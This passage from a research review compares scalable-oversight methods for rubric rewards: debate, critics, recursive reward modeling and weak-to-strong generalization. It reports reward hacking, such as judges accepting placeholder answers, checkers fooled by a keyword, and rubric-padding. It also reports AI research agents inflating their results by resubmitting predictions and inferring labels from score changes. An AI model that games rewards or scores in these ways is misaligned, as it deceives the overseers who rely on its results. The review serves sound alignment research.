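*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) has already used a discussion among AI judges to train a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Two models discussed whether an idea matched the central method of a published paper on the same question, and a third gave the verdict. On 177 examples labelled by experts, a single judge was right about 85% of the ideas it accepted. The three-model version was right about every idea it accepted, though the researchers had used the same examples to refine it. Experts also rated the trained model's ideas above those of rival systems.

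Discussion evidently made the reward harder to exploit. A single judge had approved answers that contained only a placeholder where the idea should be, because it filled in the idea itself. But the judges were much larger than the policy and could read the paper's abstract, so they were not overseeing a stronger model. The reward also has the same weakness as the physician's rubric, because an idea better than the published one earns nothing unless the two are similar.

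### Critics combined with criteria

Other researchers have combined the two methods, with a critic that writes a criterion after reading the answer. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails, and an outside tool checks it. If the answer fails, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the policy does. One requirement can be enough because of a simple equivalence:

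> an answer meets every criterion if and only if it meets the criterion it is most likely to fail

A good critic therefore makes it unnecessary to check everything else. Qwen3-8B learned to write eight-sentence biographies this way, with its facts checked against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training produced 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many checks. On programming tasks, where nobody can list all the tests a program should pass, the method also outperformed two established methods while using 9% as much training data.

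These results depend on the outside check. Wikipedia or a test program settles each dispute, so the critic gains nothing from bluffing. Pass-or-fail rewards also omit the partial credit that makes long rubrics useful.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar contest to open-ended medical questions. The policy and the rubric writer start from the same small model and train together on HealthBench. The rubric writer gets a higher reward when its criteria spread the policy's answers over a wider range of scores, cover different points, resemble the existing rubrics and help the policy improve its answers. This produced better results than fixed rubrics. However, the rubric writer is given only the question, so its criteria cannot respond to an unexpected claim in a particular answer. The contest also relied on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge.

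Ding and colleagues also report gains from a version that doesn't use existing rubrics. That version could in principle go beyond what experts wrote, but nothing in it ensures that the criteria are correct. A criterion that rewards a common medical mistake can spread the scores just as widely as one that penalises it. The similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026) has the policy write criteria and uses a frozen copy of the original policy to screen them. This screening may miss mistakes that the original policy would have made.

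A combined method for the patient on warfarin could keep the physician's closed criteria, which give a weak judge facts it may not know. A critic would search the rest of the answer for faults and have to cite a source the judge could look up. This could catch F's claim about St John's wort. The judge could also consider the research behind D if the solver could challenge a criterion in the same way. Elasky and colleagues consider rubric-graded tasks the natural next test for debate. But on a question that no source answers, the judge would have two models' arguments and no way to check the facts behind them.

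## Rubrics compared with recursive reward modeling

Debate helps a weak judge by having a second model object to the answer. Recursive reward modeling instead gives human judges AI assistants, which are trained in much the same way as the model they help to evaluate. The assistants are meant to let people supervise work that is too long or difficult for them to judge alone. An expert writing a rubric normally has no such help.

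### From easy tasks to harder ones

In ordinary reward modeling, people rate or compare a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. This works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones.

Leike and colleagues proposed extending reward modeling in steps. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them evaluate a harder task, and their feedback trains a second model. That model helps them evaluate a still harder task, and so on.

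"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel to rate it would take far too long, but assistants could summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so they can also judge whether an assistant does it well. A person then uses the assistants' reports to rate the novel.

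Recursive reward modeling assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The evaluation must also divide into parts that are each simpler than the original task. Leike and colleagues accept that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, although judging an explanation is usually easier than thinking of one. The parts must also cover everything that matters. For example, if no assistant checks whether a plot contradicts itself, training does not discourage contradictions.

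Mistakes could build up over the levels, because each assistant's errors affect the training of the next model. A simple way to picture this is:

> error at one level = new mistakes + carry-over × error at the level below

Suppose every level adds new mistakes in 2% of evaluations. If half of the errors at each level carry over to the next, the error rate goes from 2% to 3% to 3.5% and stays below 4%. But if each error causes 1.5 errors at the next level, perhaps because the next model learns to exploit it, the rate reaches 26% by the fifth level. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow or shrink. They suggest using several assistants and training assistants to look for mistakes.

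Adding levels to a chain of supervisors makes each step up in capability smaller, but every level is another place where supervision can fail. Engels and colleagues therefore calculated how many levels give the chain its best chance of success.

### A rubric as a single division

Like recursive reward modeling, a rubric divides evaluation into simpler parts, and both methods can miss errors that no part covers. Answer F, for example, earned a full rubric score despite its false claim about St John's wort.

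However, the expert divides the task only once, on her own and usually before the policy has written anything. The trained policy does not then help her evaluate a harder task. In recursive reward modeling, people look at actual outputs during training, and the reward model keeps learning from their feedback. Leike and colleagues note that in early experiments, policies learned to exploit reward models that were no longer being updated.

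One advantage of rubrics is that people can read them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a model at OpenAI to write rubrics that make an AI judge agree with an existing reward model. One rubric showed that a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences rewarded usable content, such as code or lists, even when it contained minor inaccuracies. Another reward model gave a higher score to a better-looking web page whose buttons did not work. Rubrics could help people find such faults in one level of recursive reward modeling before they build the next. But the judge using the rubrics for the ordinary-user reward model agreed with that model only about 76% of the time, so the rubrics did not capture everything it had learned.

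### An assistant that finds precedents

When a model helps an expert write a rubric, the process becomes one step of the recursion. Suppose a lawyer has to write a rubric for a memo on whether a company can stop a former manager from joining a competitor. She remembers a leading case that allows such bans for two years, and she gives 5 points to any memo that relies on it. She does not know that a recent appeal ruling has narrowed that case. A memo that applies the new ruling would lose the points, just as answer D lost points for advising against paracetamol.

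Now suppose lawyers have already trained an assistant to find precedents. They could judge its work by reading each case and deciding whether it mattered. The assistant finds the appeal ruling, and the lawyer reads it, sees that her criterion is out of date and rewrites it. Training on the new rubric can then teach a policy something the lawyer did not know when she began.

The lawyer can protect herself against some of the assistant's errors better than others. If it invents a case, she will discover this when she looks the case up. A missing case is harder to notice. Suppose she finds any relevant precedent 70% of the time and the assistant finds it 90% of the time, independently. If both search, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

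> 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97

For a memo that depends on five precedents, the chance of finding all five is then about 86%. If she stops searching because the assistant's list looks complete, the chance falls to 59%. That is still much better than the 17% she would manage alone, but she could have prevented most of the remaining possible mistakes by continuing to search.

An assistant could also help the expert confirm what it finds, for instance by pointing to the passage in which the court limits the older case, which she can then read. With this help, recursion could take a rubric further than extra hours of unaided work would. She has much less to check if the assistant predicts how a court will rule on a question that no court has considered.

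### What assistants help people notice

Early experiments tested whether a model's criticisms help people find faults in finished work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise short summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw to mislead readers, people found it 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The share of valid criticisms barely changed (71% with assistance and 73% without), so people were not simply accepting more bad ones.

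The assistant's criticisms were less helpful than human ones, so the experiment shows that an assistant weaker than the people it helps can still make up for their limited attention. It also exposed a problem for later levels. The models were better at picking out good summaries than their written criticisms would have allowed, which suggests that they could detect flaws that their criticisms left out. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A lawyer's assistant might similarly leave out information that would change a criterion.

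In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review computer code, and it was better at this than the people it helped. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, recorded their changes, and then rated criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could judge the critic on a task at which it might beat them. This setup is close to the first step that Leike and colleagues describe.

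CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone, though more than unassisted contractors did. People therefore contributed mainly by removing bad criticisms.

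The critic was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the criticism agreed that the problem was serious in 24% of cases. Without criticisms, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely.

Neither experiment used the improved feedback to train a policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but warned that a critic might introduce consistent biases. They described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling and said they did not know when another step would be appropriate.

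### Correcting a model after seeing its answer

The lawyer's own search protects her only if she keeps an open mind after seeing the assistant's suggestions. Two 2025 studies give reasons to doubt that people do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

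GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for people with the guiding questions and 74% for people without them. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They seem to have treated support for part of an answer as support for its conclusion. A bonus for correct answers did not prevent this.

The guidance was part of the problem, because experts thought only about 40% of the guiding questions would help a non-expert. A comparison group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. A comparison with only ten people proves little, but it suggests that some good researchers may do better if they form their own view first.

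Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and an AI assistant did better together than either did alone. On the exam questions, participants did worse when they talked with the model for longer than one exchange. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy beats the model as long as people can answer questions it gets wrong, so it would stop working as the model caught up with them. This makes the earlier result weaker evidence that people can supervise a model that has surpassed them.

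How an assistant presents its help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was more accurate than the workers overall (87.7% versus 75.1%), but less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers tested several forms of assistance on those sentences.

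When workers saw only the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences it had judged correctly and did not fall on sentences it had judged wrongly. When workers also saw its reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where it was right but did significantly worse than unassisted workers where it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

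The best arrangement was right 91.3% of the time. It let the AI decide the cases where the AI was confident and gave the rest to workers who saw only the evidence. Once the workers had practice, however, their unassisted accuracy rose to 82.7%, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

These results suggest that the lawyer would be better served by an assistant that shows her the relevant passages and lets her write the criterion herself. It could also mark the precedents to which it assigns the lowest confidence, so that she spends her time on those. Neither study tested specialists in their own field. A lawyer should be harder to mislead about law than a freelancer, but that advantage shrinks the further a model surpasses her.

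### Models that draft the criteria

Recent tools for writing rubrics often give the model a larger role. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write five rubrics for a prompt and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. They then check the rubric for missing criteria. In one test, a model writes an answer that meets every existing criterion, and a reviewer that has not seen the rubric looks for what the answer lacks. Leike and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, in which one assistant proposes how to divide an evaluation and another points out what the proposal omits.

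Rubricon also removes criteria that appear to reward the wrong thing, using a simple measure:

> edge = share of the stronger model's answers that meet the criterion − share of the weaker model's answers that meet it

Rubricon deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. Suppose a physician's rubric requires paracetamol for the patient on warfarin. If the stronger model draws on the newer research and suggests paracetamol in one of five answers, while the weaker model suggests it in all three, the edge is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Rubricon would delete the criterion, even if neither the physician nor the judge had spotted the mistake.

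This is a promising way to correct an expert, but it assumes that the stronger model is right where the two models differ. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, the method could delete a sound criterion that rewards brevity.

Tkachenko and colleagues measured success mainly by how closely their rubrics' rankings of answers matched those of expert-written rubrics. Agreement was 9% higher than with the best competing method. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, also scored 4.5% better on HealthBench when trained on their rubrics than when trained on those from the strongest competing method. But the main measure treats expert rubrics as the standard, so it cannot show that a rubric improves on the experts.

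No expert helped write these rubrics, though the researchers expect that experts may edit and validate them. Giving experts a finished draft to review could save them a lot of time, but Jain and colleagues found this kind of help riskiest, because experts see the model's conclusion before reaching their own.

*iRULER* (2026) tested people as they wrote rubrics with help from a model. Structured AI feedback led to better rubrics than ordinary written comments from AI, with no significant difference in the time people took, but the rubrics were scored by language models. None of these studies measures how the rubrics a specialist writes with AI help compare with those the same specialist writes alone.

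### Beyond the first level

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested several levels of criticism with people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, criticised pairs of answers, criticised pairs of those criticisms, and then judged the criticisms of criticisms. When people wrote all the answers and criticisms, accuracy on school mathematics rose at each level, from 66% to 83%, 91% and 94%. A majority vote among unaided answers, which took about the same total effort, reached 86%.

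The results were less encouraging when people judged material written by AI on questions that were too hard for most of them:

| Questions and AI model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging criticisms | Judging criticisms of criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

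Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's answers. The last level lowered accuracy in all three cases, by at most about three questions in 64. The experiment did not train a model at any level.

Summarising books is the clearest case of using several levels of recursion on an open-ended task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short sections of novels, then to summarise those summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. At the higher levels, people could use the summaries from the level below to judge the result quickly without reading the book. The final summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. The judges lacked time rather than ability, since they could have read the books themselves.

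In a more recent example from mathematics, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that checks proofs and a further check on whether the faults it reports are real. The proof checker then helps to train the model that writes proofs. As the proofs became harder to check, the researchers used more computation to label them automatically, and those labels improved the checker without further human marking. The resulting model did well on competition problems. Proofs can take many forms, but each is either valid or not, so training at every level has a clear target.

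Other recursive systems divide up the work more than the supervision. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), agents learn to delegate parts of a task to other agents, with help from trained rubrics. They do so in text games, where success is easy to check.

None of these experiments had a specialist go through two levels of assisted rubric writing. The lawyer would reach the second level when the policy trained on her memo rubrics helped her write a rubric for something harder, such as a strategy for a whole lawsuit. She could still look up every case it cited, but she would rely on it much more for how the cases fit together. If her first rubrics had taught it any mistakes about that, its advice to her would repeat them.

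## Rubrics compared with weak-to-strong generalization

Debate and recursive reward modeling are both meant to improve people's judgments. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the flaws in those judgments uncorrected and relies on the strong model's existing capabilities, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also detect, to some degree, whether the code follows the user's instructions.

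### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling for performance. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

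The tests covered chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. The table shows how much of the performance gap the strong model recovered.

| Task | Plain training on weak labels | With additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | about half | nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on the supervisor | higher, with intermediate models passing on the labels |
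| Reward modeling | about 10% | 30–40%, but only by using correct labels to decide when to stop |

The improvement on language questions came from an extra term in training, which lets the strong model keep its own opinion when it is confident:

> training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's own verdict

α rose to 0.75 for the largest models. If the weak label is 0 and the strong model's prediction is 1, the target is 0.75, so training favours the strong model's prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

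Reward modeling is the most like marking answers against a rubric of the three tasks, and it had by far the worst result. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They did not use their reward models to train a policy, so they could not see whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward models' remaining errors.

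### When a student surpasses its labels

The strong model needs some grasp of the task before it is trained on the labels. Burns and colleagues improved their reward models by first training them on the text of the conversations, without saying which answers people preferred. In an experiment on images, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy supplied labels for a stronger vision model that had never trained on labelled images. The stronger model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. But the language models' training data probably included human discussions of many of the test tasks, so knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to bring out.

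The supervisor's errors also have to be irregular. If a physician labels ten similar cases and gets two wrong through carelessness, the student can learn the pattern in the other eight. But if she gets all ten wrong because of a mistaken belief about paracetamol, the pattern the student can learn from her labels is her mistake.

Burns and colleagues confirmed this by giving students labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the supervisor's errors were easy to reproduce. In the most extreme test, every question included the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could simply copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence term. This result could matter more for future models than it did for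 GPT-4, because they may be very good at predicting what people will say.

Later theory mostly fits these findings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's gain to how far its predictions differ from the teacher's, so a student that copies the teacher perfectly gains nothing. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes a best case, in simplified networks, where the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which the student improves less or not at all.

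More training on weak labels can make the student worse. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that with plenty of data, a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training and may then deteriorate. Burns and colleagues saw the same with real models, where the accuracy of a student much stronger than its supervisor often began to fall before it had gone through the data once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests a possible reason, that a student with a limited number of labels cannot reproduce its teacher exactly. This is a concern for rubrics because a judge can score any number of answers with one rubric, and each score repeats the rubric's mistakes.

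### The method since 2023

Recovering people's preferences from weak labels is still difficult. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 Anthropic project in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on chat preferences. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97%.

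The 97% probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest, and some worked out correct labels from changes in their score. The best method carried over to mathematics and code, but another method the researchers tried worked only for mathematics. When they applied one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, performance improved by half a point, which could be due to chance.

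Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the strong model often ended up worse than its weak supervisors when the data changed. They got better results by using several supervisors and having the strong model learn to give more weight to the more accurate ones. A policy trained on rubrics would face a similar change if specialists wrote criteria for cases they understood and users then asked about cases the specialists did not understand.

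Researchers have begun to combine the approach with reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first trains a small model by reinforcement learning and then measures how training changed it:

> reward for a token = log-probability after the small model's training − log-probability before it

A larger model trains on this reward, using text it writes itself. It learns from the small model's improvement rather than imitating its answers, so it can get better even though the small model is weaker. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) keeps the original reward and uses the small model's change only to adjust the size of the larger model's updates. If the small model had trained on rubrics, the larger one might learn its better habits this way, but it might also learn to pad its answers.

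### One wrong criterion and thousands of rubrics

Within one prompt, a rubric's mistakes are completely consistent. The physician's criterion about paracetamol takes 3 points from every answer that, like D, correctly advises against the drug. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the policy writes the answers it learns from. As it gives the outdated advice more often, it produces fewer answers like D.

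Across thousands of prompts, however, different specialists write the criteria, and one policy learns from all of them. Suppose 100 prompts turn on the same medical question, and each rubric rewards either the right answer or the wrong one:

> overall pull towards the right answer = share of rubrics that are right − share that are wrong

If 70 of the 100 rubrics are right, the pull is 0.4, and the policy should learn the right answer despite the other 30. If only 40 are right, the pull is −0.2, and training on more prompts of the same kind makes the policy worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar condition for training with an unreliable checker. The checker must accept a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

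Experiments in mathematics and programming show that random errors can cancel in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so that wrong answers earned credit and right ones did not. This is close to having wrong rubrics for 40% of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half of the questions reversed, it learned nothing. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so tolerance varies a good deal between models. In programming, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a drop of less than 1 point with up to 20% of answer groups corrupted and about 2 points with 30%, but does not claim that training can withstand persistent biases.

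Specialists' mistakes are unlikely to be random. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review replaced some or all of the answer key with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A misconception common among physicians is probably also common in the medical text a model is trained on, so these wrong answers resemble a shared misconception more closely than random reversals do.

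Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and regular errors by training small models on arithmetic with a checker whose faults they controlled. Random errors mostly slowed learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

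Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The physician's rubric also marks down a correct answer, Answer D, but the policy has no equally good alternative. The rubric gives full marks to the outdated advice, so the policy can earn the points most easily by continuing to give that advice. Egashira and colleagues list rubric rewards among the settings that still need this kind of test.

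The evidence on rubrics themselves concerns mistakes that many rubrics share. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the rubrics lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out criteria did much less damage. Mahmoud and colleagues found a bias towards including things, which also did not cancel out across thousands of prompts because it pushed in the same direction on almost all of them.

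Combining good criteria with the wrong formula can give the scores a shared fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up points lets a model compensate for missing the critical decision by giving unrequested advice. In one medical emergency, the trained model first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters. Its answers covered more of the rubric than the untrained model's but did worse on separate criteria from physicians. The paper keeps the criteria's content but groups them into a few broader dimensions, so that minor points cannot easily outweigh a serious omission.

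A single bad rubric may also teach the model a habit that spreads to other tasks. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* warns that criteria based on too literal a reading of a request train the model to favour surface wording over context. A factual mistake about warfarin should spread less widely. The hopeful case depends on how far the factual mistakes of different specialists cancel out, which none of these experiments measured.

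### Verdicts and reasons

Weak labels take very little effort to give. The physician can read answers B and D, prefer B and move on to the next pair. She can also use knowledge she would struggle to put into words. To write a rubric, she has to state her reasons, such as that an answer should suggest paracetamol, and decide how much each one counts.

The advantage of reasons is that someone else can check them. A pharmacologist could read the rubric, see that the criterion about paracetamol is out of date, and correct the score of every answer to that prompt by changing one line. If the physician had given only verdicts, the same mistake might have affected hundreds of them, with no record of which ones. Reasons can also convey more of an expert's knowledge, as Ye and Benton found when they compared training a judge on written comments with training it on scores.

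On the other hand, writing a belief down makes its errors more consistent. Physicians who judge answers one at a time make some inconsistent mistakes, which a strong model could partly average out. A rubric removes that inconsistency, so the model can't average out its errors this way. Verdicts may therefore be better where experts are careless or undecided, and rubrics where one expert can catch another's mistake. Neither helps with a mistake that all experts make consistently. Recchia and colleagues point out that verdicts can also have consistent errors, because the people who give them have biases.

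### Letting the model overrule the rubric

Developers could combine the two methods by treating rubric scores as weak labels. They would score pairs of answers to thousands of prompts with rubrics, then train a strong model to predict which answer in each pair scored higher. Because the model would not see the rubrics, it could not check answers against the criterion about paracetamol and would have to learn what high-scoring answers have in common. Its predictions would then replace the rubric scores as the reward for the policy.

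With the confidence term, this model could still favor D, even though the rubric's label for "D is better than B" is 0. If the model strongly favors D, the target becomes 0.75, and training reinforces that judgment. But the target would also be 0.75 if the physician were right and the model were wrong, because the formula includes the model's judgment but not the reasons for it.

The agents in the study by Wen and colleagues found a more careful method, which estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based partly on the weak supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model gives the same verdict when the question is reworded. This method recovered 78% of the gap on chat preferences but brought no clear gain on Anthropic's production data. It still relies on the strong model's opinion being informative where the weak label is not.

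Counting how often a strong model disagrees with rubrics doesn't show which is right. Suppose the rubrics pick the better answer in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and the model disagrees with them in 140. Both columns below fit those figures.

| | Independent errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 810 |
| Model right, rubric wrong | 95 | 50 |
| Rubric right, model wrong | 45 | 90 |
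| Both wrong | 5 | 50 |

In the first column, the model is right 95% of the time, and about two-thirds of its overrides are improvements. In the second, it is right 86% of the time, and almost two-thirds of its overrides are mistakes. A developer without the correct answers would see the same 140 disagreements in both cases. The model and the rubrics could easily share errors, since both draw on the same medical literature. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues more generally that combining safety methods gives little extra protection if they fail under the same conditions.

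*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies cases where a strong model is confidently wrong about something its supervisor does not understand. It tests four training methods, including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, and suggests that variance in the strong model can serve as an early warning. This might help identify overrides the model is unsure about, but it would be less useful against mistakes the model makes consistently and confidently.

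It would be safer to have the strong model flag possible errors in rubrics without letting it change the reward. A rubric gives reasons, so the physician can trace a disagreement to a particular criterion. Without the criterion about paracetamol, B and D would both get full marks, so she would know to check that criterion by reading the newer research or asking a pharmacologist. With only a verdict, she would know that the model chose D but not which of her beliefs that choice contradicted.

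This would focus expert time on 140 of 1,000 comparisons, though it would miss those where the model and the rubric were both wrong. Egashira and colleagues offer some evidence on how often training needs a reliable check. Using a correct checker at one step in ten largely repaired the milder failures, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Physicians can provide such checks only where they can find out the right answer. Where they can't, keeping the rubric limits the policy to what specialists already believe, while accepting the override leaves specialists unable to tell whether the policy has improved.
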